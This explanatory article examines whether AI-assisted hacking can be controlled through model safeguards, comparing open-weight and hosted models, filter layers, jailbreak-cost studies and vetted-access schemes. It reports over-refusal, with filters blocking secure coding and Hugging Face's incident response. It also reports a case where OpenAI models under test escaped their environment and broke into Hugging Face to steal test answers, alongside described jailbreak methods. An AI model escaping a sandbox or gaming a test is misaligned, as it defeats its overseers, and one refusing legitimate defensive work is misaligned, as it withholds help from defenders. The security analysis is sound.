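# Can the hacking help that AI models give be controlled at the level of the tool?

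## Cyber-capable models and the points at which misuse can be controlled

A cyber-capable AI model is a language model that can find security flaws in software and write working attacks on them. Most are general-purpose models whose hacking skill comes with their skill at writing code. This skill is dual-use, because a bank testing its own systems needs much the same help as a gang attacking that bank. Developers try to help the bank and stop the gang by adding safeguards. They train the model to decline harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and check who its users are. During 2026, though, models with similar skill and few effective safeguards became free to download, and security specialists now disagree about how much the safeguards on other models still achieve.

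### What an intrusion consists of

An attacker has to get through several steps to profit from a company's network, which security specialists call a kill chain. The attacker finds a vulnerability (a flaw in software the company runs), builds an exploit (a working way to abuse the flaw), and uses it to get in. Many attackers skip the first two steps by using a stolen password or a deceptive email. The first machine they reach is rarely the one they want, so they move through the network, gaining permissions, until they control something valuable. Finally, they profit by selling the access, stealing data, or locking the company's files and demanding a ransom.

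Models now help with most of this. There is plenty of evidence that they can find flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

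Turning a flaw into an attack used to need rare expertise. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that this step worried them most when they tested Mythos Preview at Anthropic, because the model could turn flaws into exploits and combine them into a complete attack chain. In the Linux kernel, for example, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's access to full control of the machine.

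The best evidence on movement through a network comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It built a simulated corporate network, "The Last Ones", where an attack takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover and would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, a newer version finished in 6 of 10 attempts and also solved a second simulation that no earlier model had solved, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. No defenders were watching these networks, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that the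 model can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has a way in.

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a real case in which a lone hacker of modest skill broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two older models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. OALABS Research, which obtained the hacker's working files, found that vague instructions often sufficed. The models looked for exposed services, wrote exploit code, checked that the access worked and harvested data.

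There is little evidence about whether such attacks would be profitable. AISI's simulation ends at takeover, and none of these tests cover the buyers, negotiation and money laundering needed to profit from a captured network.

### Hosted models, open-weight models and what people add to them

A model's weights are the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts, and they store what the model has learned. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* compares them to dials. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers. Users send it requests but never hold the weights, so the provider can log and filter those requests and close users' accounts. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model privately and alter it.

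AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the advantages of open-weight models for their users, who keep their data to themselves, pay only for computing, and need not worry that a provider will change or retire the model. But monitoring, classifiers (separate programs that judge whether a request or an answer is harmful) and account bans all depend on controlling access to the model, and a developer who publishes the weights permanently gives up that control. Refusal training remains in the published weights, but someone who has them can often reverse it easily.

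People can extend what a model can do through scaffolding and fine-tuning. Scaffolding is software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to work. In June 2025 Anthropic reported that models with no special training for hacking could carry out multistage attacks on networks of dozens of machines once researchers gave them a suitable toolkit. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of tasks, and it can add skill or remove refusals. Anyone can do either to an open-weight model without asking its developer, so a test of the model as published may understate the capabilities an attacker will eventually have.

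### Absolute and marginal uplift

Uplift is the increase in what a person can do with a model, compared with what they could do without it. Marginal uplift is the part that one particular model adds to the other models and tools already available. Suppose V(S) measures what a given attacker can achieve with a set of tools S. If B stands for ordinary tools such as search engines and bug-finding programs, and A for everything now available, other AI models included, then for a model M:

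- absolute uplift = V(B + M) − V(B)
- marginal uplift = V(A + M) − V(A)

The two can come far apart. Take an attacker who can break into 2 of 10 test networks with ordinary tools, 6 with either of two similar models, and still 6 with both. Each model has an absolute uplift of 4 and, given the other, a marginal uplift of zero. Both developers can truthfully report that their own release changes nothing, although the two models together have tripled what the attacker can do. (The numbers are invented, but the structure recurs whenever several developers release comparable models.)

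Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built the standard framework for thinking about this. They ask how much risk open models add beyond closed models or older technology, and they want anyone who claims a risk to work through six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
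3. Establish what defenses already exist.
4. Show evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defenses.
5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the list and found six incomplete. They also ran the steps for automated vulnerability detection and judged the marginal risk low. Attackers already had automated bug-finding tools, defenders could use the new models too, and the authors knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used an open model this way.

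Kapoor and colleagues explicitly based that verdict on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defense would not shift dramatically as models improved. The verdict also covered only finding flaws. They noted that writing malware would need its own analysis. The exploit-building that later alarmed Cheng and colleagues would need one too. The 2024 finding is therefore little evidence either way about the models of 2026, but the six steps still apply.

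Much depends on what the baseline A includes. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as good as possible at hacking exercises and compared it with other models. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that the fine-tuned model still fell short of o3, one of the company's hosted models. But o3 is part of a criminal's baseline only if it will help the criminal. Kapoor and colleagues likewise argue that nobody should assume a closed release is safe without checking how well its safeguards hold.

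### The releases of 2026

The dispute over safeguards grew out of a handful of releases within one year.

- April: Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 and held it back from general release, giving it to eleven partner organizations and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) carried word that OpenAI was preparing a similarly narrow release of a comparable model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared the same month, and AISI counts it and Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in cyber ability since its testing began.
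- June: The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on June 16. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, judged its cyber ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model from February. It cost roughly half as much to run as the leading American models, by the account in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).
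- July: Another Chinese company, Moonshot, announced Kimi K3 and later published its weights. It scored close to the best hosted models on popular benchmarks, yet British testers found it far behind them at hacking, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.
- August: Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, having trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities. At first only selected security partners could use it, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes. By mid-September CAISI was assessing it as an open-weight model.
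- October and November: Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October and said it had deliberately reduced the model's hacking ability, AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported. The weights were to follow in November.

### Three points of control

Someone who wants to prevent AI-assisted hacking can act on the inputs, on the tool or on the end use.

One point of control is a model's inputs, meaning the chips, training data and weights it needs to exist and run. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing the model's weights. This kind of control has to be applied before release, because the developer can't redo it once the weights are published.

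The tool layer consists of the controls attached to the model itself, which are what its developer trains it to do, the filters around it, and who may use it. Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview is one such control, as are the blocking classifiers on its later models, which it relaxes for security professionals who pass a check. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) divides this layer into model-level safeguards, which change the weights, and system-level safeguards, which filter or monitor from outside. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

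End-use controls apply to the harmful act, the attacker, the proceeds or the target, whatever tool the attacker used. In June 2026 an international police operation called Endgame broke up SocGholish, a criminal network that spread malware through fake software updates. Uren reports that the operation took down 106 servers and domains, and that Dutch police cleaned 14,971 websites. The operation did not depend on whether a person, a hosted model or an open-weight model had written the criminals' code.

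*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) makes the best-known case for controlling misuse mainly at the point of end use. Its two authors, who also co-wrote the marginal-risk framework, argue that whether an output does harm usually depends on context the model never sees. A phishing email, for example, is malicious because of the web page or attachment behind it, which an attacker need not show the model. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would therefore have to refuse to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that "can't be used for bad things", and argue that defenses belong mainly downstream, in tools such as email scanners.

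The hacker in Uren's account fits the argument well, because the requests looked like legitimate security testing and the two hosted models raised ten flags between them across more than 1,000 sessions. Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions for material that is harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children. They also concede that providers of closed models can monitor queries and spot malicious users afterwards. They consider this far easier than building safety into the model, since an analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account together. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others do not, so a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. For hacking, the disagreement is partly about how much a filter can infer from a request. It can infer more from a request for a working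 exploit against a particular company's server than from a request for a polite email, but professional testers ask for such exploits too.

### The replication argument

Narayanan and Kapoor's point would hold even if every model in the world sat on a provider's server. A different argument against safeguards starts from the models that don't. Uren gives a blunt version of it, calling the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". Laid out in steps, it goes:

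1. Safeguards bind only the models that carry them.
2. Comparable ability is available without them.
3. Blocked attackers will switch to it at little cost.
4. So safeguards do not reduce harm.

A filter on Anthropic's servers has no effect on a copy of GLM-5.3 running on someone's own machine. But many people who use open-weight models rent them from hosting companies, which know what models they are serving and could monitor their use. Narayanan and Kapoor proposed in 2024 that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should have to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. Such a requirement would extend some safeguards to models whose developers added none.

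The claim about comparable ability got much stronger in the autumn. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits on its own. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, though CAISI also singled out GLM-5.3 for its cyber ability. Critics dispute the word "comparable". An open-weight model that matches the hosted models of four to seven months ago, the lag AISI estimated in the summer, does not match today's, and Kimi K3 is close to the leading models in general ability but well behind them in hacking.

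Price would not stop a blocked attacker from switching to another model. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two both Chinese open-weight models. Uren thinks the hacker of the 14 companies could now do the same work with a model running locally, but that case is poor evidence about switching because the hosted models hardly ever blocked the hacker. The main objection is that switching takes more than buying a new tool. After the police took down a popular data-stealing program in November 2025, the security company Proofpoint observed that the program's criminal customers had to spend time and effort rebuilding their methods around a replacement. It is unclear whether changing AI models is as difficult as changing malware, though the largest open-weight models do need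 powerful hardware or a hosting company willing to run them.

The conclusion also assumes that harm depends on whether attackers get the ability, not on when they get it. Defenders of safeguards deny this. Fasano and colleagues say that the restricted release of Mythos Preview let trusted defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything similar, and once a user has installed the fix for a flaw, no model can exploit it on that machine. But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes the fix and users install it. The events of October 2026 can be read either way. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his earlier view after a rush of critical disclosures that people had begun to call "Black October". He thinks the cyber risks of AI started to materialize then, but he also sees the strain on emergency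 responders as a sign that the system is working, with more people and money going into repairs.

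## How hosted models refuse, filter and monitor cyber requests

How much an attacker gains by switching to an unguarded model depends on how well the safeguards on other models work. Anthropic has described in detail the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, which it released on June 9, 2026 alongside Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 is for general use and has strong safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work.

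### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a user asks Fable 5 to write a working exploit for a flaw in a particular company's web server. The user could be a tester the company hired or a thief.

A classifier screens the request before Fable 5 receives it. Anthropic trains its classifiers to sort cyber requests into four groups:

- Prohibited use, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power plant. The classifiers should always block it.
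- High-risk dual use, such as developing exploits or penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission, to find its weak points). Anthropic blocks this too, until it has better ways to limit it to people it knows to be legitimate.
- Low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems or finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction.
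- Benign use, such as secure coding, fixing known flaws, analyzing logs and responding to an attack. Anthropic does not intend to block it.

The exploit request belongs to the second group, so the classifier should stop it whoever sent it. A classifier that works from the text of a request can't check who the user is or whether the company agreed to the test, and an attacker can lie about both.

If the classifier lets the request through, the model itself may still refuse, because Anthropic has trained it to decline dangerous requests. A model can take into account the purpose a user gives, which helps honest users but also lets dishonest ones, like the hacker in Uren's account, try to avoid a refusal by lying about their purpose.

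Classifiers also check what the model writes, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). These checks can catch a dangerous answer to an innocent-looking question, but not a harmless answer that is later put to harmful use. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed in 2024 that people can spread harmless-looking parts of a task over several models, so that no single provider sees the whole task.

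When a classifier flags a request, Fable 5 either gives no answer or hands the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, and Anthropic notifies the user. After a handover, the user still gets help, but without the stronger model's extra ability. This makes sense only if Opus 4.8 adds little to what an attacker could get elsewhere. Anthropic has since extended the arrangement to other models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists exploit writing, penetration testing and scanning compiled programs for flaws among the requests that Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 may pass to Opus 4.8. Both will still scan source code. A company usually has the source code of its own software, while an outsider often has only the compiled program, so the distinction is a rough proxy for who is asking.

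The last layer is a review after the fact. Anthropic searches its records for patterns of misuse, and users of Fable 5 have to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days, as *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes. By the time an analyst spots a pattern, though, the attacker may already have the exploit. The provider can close the account, but unless it checks identities, the attacker may open another. The retention rule also led some organizations that wanted to test Fable 5 to withhold their proprietary test questions.

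### Where Anthropic draws the line on finding flaws

Exploit writing is relatively easy to classify as risky, but finding vulnerabilities is harder to classify because defenders have to find them before they can fix them. Anthropic's solution is based on marginal uplift. It tries to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, and to leave it free to find the rest.

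The same idea underlies Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards. The scale combines four scores: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily other people could get hold of it. If the first score is zero, the jailbreak is rated as only informational, regardless of the other three.

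Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have been serious because, Anthropic assumes, no other tool could have found it. The same jailbreak would rate zero today, even though the model does the same thing, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

This is a sensible way to decide which jailbreak to fix first. It is weaker as a rule for what to allow because, as is usual with marginal measures, several developers can each justify relaxing their filters by pointing to the others' models. The rule also lets a developer with weak safeguards influence what more careful developers permit.

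### Why cyber requests are hard to filter

Narayanan and Kapoor's exception for material that is harmful in any context doesn't cover exploits, because a hired tester and a thief may need the same one for the same server and ask for it in the same words. Even a better classifier can't distinguish identical requests by their text alone. The provider needs other information, such as who the user is.

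Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly practice some of the techniques it prohibits, such as evading detection software and moving data out of a network. It blocks them anyway, on the grounds that they help attackers far more than defenders and are common in real attacks.

Security work also overlaps with ordinary programming. Two days after the release of Fable 5, the security specialist Matt Suiche had complained to TechCrunch, according to The Context (2026), that a request to "write secure code" was enough to switch him to the weaker model. Suiche suspected that the classifiers were reacting to vocabulary. Another researcher said that asking for a code review triggered them. Anthropic lists secure coding as benign, so these were mistakes by its own standard, though it had chosen to accept the risk of such mistakes.

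Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. It calls this a safety margin, and made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a trick that gets a user slightly past the filter may yield only harmless material.

Every classifier involves some trade-off of this kind. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company began with a very broad biology filter so that it could release the model while it worked on a more precise one. A very broad filter on hacking causes more problems for a model that people use to write software, because it blocks requests that are central to their work.

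### Why most flags are wrong

Malicious requests are rare, and this makes most flags wrong even when the classifier is good. Take 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious. Suppose that the classifier catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

- True flags: 95% of 100 = 95
- False flags: 1% of 999,900 = 9,999
- Share of flags that are right: 95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%

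Fewer than one in a hundred flagged requests is malicious. In general, if p is the malicious share of all requests, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the malicious share of flagged requests is dp / (dp + f(1 − p)). When p is tiny, f matters much more than d. Perfect detection would raise the share in this case only from 0.94% to 0.99%. For half the flagged requests to be malicious, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500.

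A provider in this position can't ban everyone it flags, because almost all of them would be innocent. But it can give them a slightly worse model for one answer. Probably the best argument for the handover to Opus 4.8 is that each mistaken flag does so little harm that the provider can tolerate many of them.

The mistakes aren't spread evenly across requests, however. Suppose 50,000 of the million requests concern security and all the false flags are among them. An overall false-alarm rate of 1% then becomes 20% for people doing legitimate security work. A provider can truthfully report that its filter rarely disrupts its users' work, even though it often disrupts the work of defenders.

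Malicious users are easier to tell from ordinary ones when flags are counted across a whole account. At the rates above, someone who sends 20 malicious requests gets 19 flags on average, and an ordinary user who sends 20 requests gets 0.2. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that it is easier to spot malicious users afterwards than to judge requests one by one. But if 20% of a security professional's requests are wrongly flagged, 20 requests produce four flags on average, and an attacker who passes for a professional may get no more than that. Uren's hacker set off about one flag per hundred sessions, as many as an innocent person who sent one request per session would set off at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

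Few real figures are available. *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that over 95% of Fable 5 sessions in Anthropic's early data ran without a handover to Opus. Handovers in the remaining sessions could have come from the cyber filter, the biology and chemistry filters, or the filters against copying the model's abilities. The figure doesn't separate justified handovers from unjustified ones, but if malicious users are anywhere near as rare as in the example, very few were justified.

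### How well the layers hold

The published tests differ in how hard the tester tried, and they make most sense in that order.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported on offensive hacking tasks that SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, set for AI models. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its cyber benchmark, while the open-weight GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the American government's testers at CAISI, is slightly more favourable to GLM-5.2 and calls its performance on safeguards and security "mixed". The result suits SaferAI, whose Henry Papadatos argues that nobody should open-source dangerous capabilities, but a count of refusals leaves little room for interpretation. The test does not show how Opus 4.7 would fare against someone determined to get around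 the refusals.

In September 2026, Fasano and colleagues tried to get past the safeguards with simple techniques, which usually worked on GLM-5.3 and never on the safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic was evaluating its own models and a competitor's, but the direction of the result is easy to believe because SaferAI found much the same contrast between earlier models from the two companies. The test covered only simple techniques, and an attacker who fails with those can try harder ones.

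The research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defines as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as hacking or chemical weapons. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI built a toolkit that automatically recombines known jailbreak methods and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four hosted models. The estimate assumes that the attacker already has the same toolkit.

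| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | $24 for hacking alone, $58 for one that worked in every field tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | none found; over $14,000 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | none found; over $14,000 if one exists |

Hosting a model doesn't by itself make it hard to misuse. The best-defended models cost at least a couple of hundred times as much to break as Grok 4.5, and FAR.AI says developers already use defenses against every weakness it found. But the dollar figures measure only the cost of searching with one toolkit, and anyone who finds a universal jailbreak can reuse it. For some models, adding human expertise produced ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The measure also counts how many harmful requests a jailbreak unlocks, not how much the answers would help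 a capable attacker, which is the first criterion on Anthropic's scale.

FAR.AI has a stake in the ranking's results. It launched the ranking together with a minimum standard for safeguards that it wants governments to use in procurement, and a wide gap between models makes a standard look necessary. It also worked with OpenAI to test GPT-5 and improve its safeguards, according to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, and an OpenAI model ranked as one of the two strongest. These interests are a reason to want a second tester for the models that withstood its attacks, but not to doubt the cheap jailbreaks, which FAR.AI actually found.

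Experts at the UK's AI Security Institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the deployed version kept the institute from checking whether the final ones worked. The jailbreak result is particularly useful because the institute is a government body with no model to sell.

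The figures of six hours for GPT-5.5 and more than $14,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol do not necessarily conflict, because the models differ and an expert who learns from each failure attacks differently from a program that recombines known tricks. Safeguards have also been improving. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared two models released six months apart and found that jailbreaking the stronger one took 40 times as much expert effort, at least for certain kinds of malicious request. It also reported vulnerabilities in every system the institute had tested. These results suggest that the best safeguards stop casual misuse and slow down skilled attackers, but that a skilled attacker with enough time will probably still get through.

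### What happens when someone gets through

A provider that learns of a jailbreak can repair a hosted model, and Fable 5 is an early example. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, three days after their release. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

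Anthropic says the jailbreak was minor. In its tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It also says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic was eager to get its models back on the market, so it had a strong reason to describe the problem as small, but other people can check its comparison with weaker models.

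Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A provider that responds to each reported jailbreak by widening its filter will gradually block more legitimate work unless it also makes the filter more precise.

### What the safeguards cost defenders

Security practitioners ran into these filters before Fable 5. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Anthropic's coding tool in April to look for interesting patterns in some new configuration options of Git, a program for tracking changes to code. The tool blocked the request as a cyber violation.

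Filters also make models harder to evaluate, as with SaferAI's unfinished benchmark. When Fable 5 came out, several independent organizations reported that they couldn't fully evaluate it because it refused some test questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, professional testers could not readily tell which model they were getting. This makes it hard for outsiders to check a developer's claims about its strongest public model.

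The most often cited case involves Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype (OpenAI, 2026). To measure their full ability, it had reduced their refusals and left off the classifiers it uses in its products. The models broke out of the test environment, reached the internet, and got into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test.

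Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes how the company's staff used AI models to help reconstruct an intruder's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading hosted models. The analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials in it had to leave the company.

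The disclosure names none of the providers, and Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) mentions only an unnamed model from a leading American company. Later, *AI safety regulations in the U.S. could give hackers an edge* (2026) noted that Hugging Face's second post about the incident named only Anthropic, and *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identified the models as Claude Opus and Fable. If these accounts are right, the block was an error by Anthropic's own standard, because its list of benign uses includes log analysis, incident response and taking malware apart to study it.

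Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and advocate of open models, uses the incident to argue in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* that open models make cyber defense easier and so increase safety. A closed model carried out the attack, guardrails stopped other closed models from helping the defenders, and an open model assisted the defense. Hugging Face drew a narrower lesson. It wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised defenders to set up a capable model on their own machines before they need it.

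The incident is strong evidence that a filter can lock out a genuine defender during an emergency, but it is not evidence that safeguards fail to stop attackers, because OpenAI had deliberately weakened or removed the safeguards on the models that carried out the attack. Hugging Face was also unusually well placed to run its own large model, and many organizations that suffer break-ins are not.

OpenAI responded by admitting Hugging Face to its trusted access program, which gives approved defenders fuller use of its models' cyber abilities. It also encouraged other defenders to apply. Anthropic says more generally that it is working to make the safeguards on its Fable models more precise, with fewer false alarms. OpenAI's remedy uses information about the user to tell defenders from attackers when their requests are identical, but it helps in an emergency only if the defender got access before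 the attack began.

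## Releasing the strongest cyber models only to vetted users

Vetted access means that a developer checks who its users are and what they want to do before it gives them a stronger model or relaxes the safeguards on an ordinary one. OpenAI has run such a scheme since February 2026, first as Trusted Access for Cyber and now as Daybreak. Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April to share Claude Mythos Preview with selected organizations, and Z.ai briefly limited GLM-5.3 to chosen partners in August.

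### From judging the request to judging the person

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that users need checking because defenders and attackers may send identical requests. By April, OpenAI had adopted the more general principle that risk depends on the user, the evidence for trusting that user and the level of access, as well as on the model (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026).

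In the earlier example of an invented million requests, 50,000 concern security. Suppose these include all 100 malicious requests, which look just like the rest. A provider that judges only the text can answer all 50,000, which helps the attackers, or refuse them all, which turns away 49,900 honest requests. Now suppose the provider checks its users, and the people who pass send 80% of the honest requests but only 5% of the malicious ones. If it answers only those people, it answers 39,920 honest requests and 5 malicious ones. The classifier hasn't improved, so the whole gain comes from the gap between 80% and 5%. Vetting therefore works only if attackers find it much harder to pass than defenders do.

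Vetting may not take long. AppSec Santa (2026) published a security researcher's account of being blocked by Claude's safeguards in the morning and approved by Anthropic that afternoon. A quick decision helps a defender in an emergency but leaves little time to investigate the applicant.

A user's identity is also only partial evidence of what they will do. A genuine penetration tester can attack a system without its owner's permission. OpenAI's rules allow work only on systems that users own or have explicit permission to test, but an identity check can't establish that permission. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) says that expanding access responsibly would require more confidence about who users are, which systems they are targeting, and whether the work is authorized.

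OpenAI and Anthropic both still judge requests from vetted users. OpenAI continued to block these users from using GPT-5.5 to steal credentials, deploy malware or exploit other people's systems. The security company Cycode explained when it joined Anthropic's program that approval allows high-risk dual-use work but never work in the prohibited category.

### An application to OpenAI, step by step

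Suppose an independent researcher wants fewer refusals from OpenAI's models. The process, as OpenAI sets it out for users, goes roughly like this:

1. The researcher must be at least 18, be in a region where OpenAI offers Daybreak, and have a paid plan. The account also needs stronger login protection, including a physical security key whose credentials nobody can copy to another device.
2. Once the account qualifies, the researcher proves their identity. OpenAI may ask about the planned work too.
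3. OpenAI decides. It weighs identity, risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Its support staff can't overturn a refusal or give details of the checks behind it.
4. A successful applicant gets Daybreak Blue, the lower of two tiers. Individuals can't currently apply for the higher one, Daybreak Red, though a few have it as an exception.
5. The safeguards stay at their normal level until the researcher turns Daybreak on for a request.
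6. OpenAI monitors use, and some requests still trigger a block. The researcher may not resell access or build it into a product for customers.
7. A researcher who turns off the login protection, or no longer has a qualifying key, can lose approval. Getting it back means proving identity again and going through another review.

A company's administrator applies for access and describes the company's security work. If OpenAI approves the company, the company chooses which employees and projects may use Daybreak. A company with Red access needs further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's most specialized hacking model. According to OpenAI, the company can then reach the model through OpenAI's programming interface only from approved network addresses.

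These checks can fail for mundane reasons. OpenAI has admitted to a technical error in its verification process. It then removed access from the affected Blue accounts and told their owners to reapply, which protected the scheme but cut off users who may have done nothing wrong.

### What each tier unlocks

In February, OpenAI used automated identity checks for individuals and offered more permissive models to a limited set of organizations. In April, it announced that it was expanding access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It offered the most thoroughly vetted users GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer requests and can analyze compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI added the Blue and Red tiers in August.

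GPT-6 Cyber came out on November 5 for a small number of approved customers, because of concerns that it could supercharge attacks in the wrong hands, as Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reported. Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks are among its users, according to O’Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*. By late November, OpenAI had arranged access as follows:

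| Model | Unvetted user | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organization has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
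| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

An independent researcher with Blue approval gets no special treatment on the newest models. OpenAI became stricter with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "critical" for cybersecurity. That rating means the model may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). OpenAI says it is working to make Astra refuse Blue users less often.

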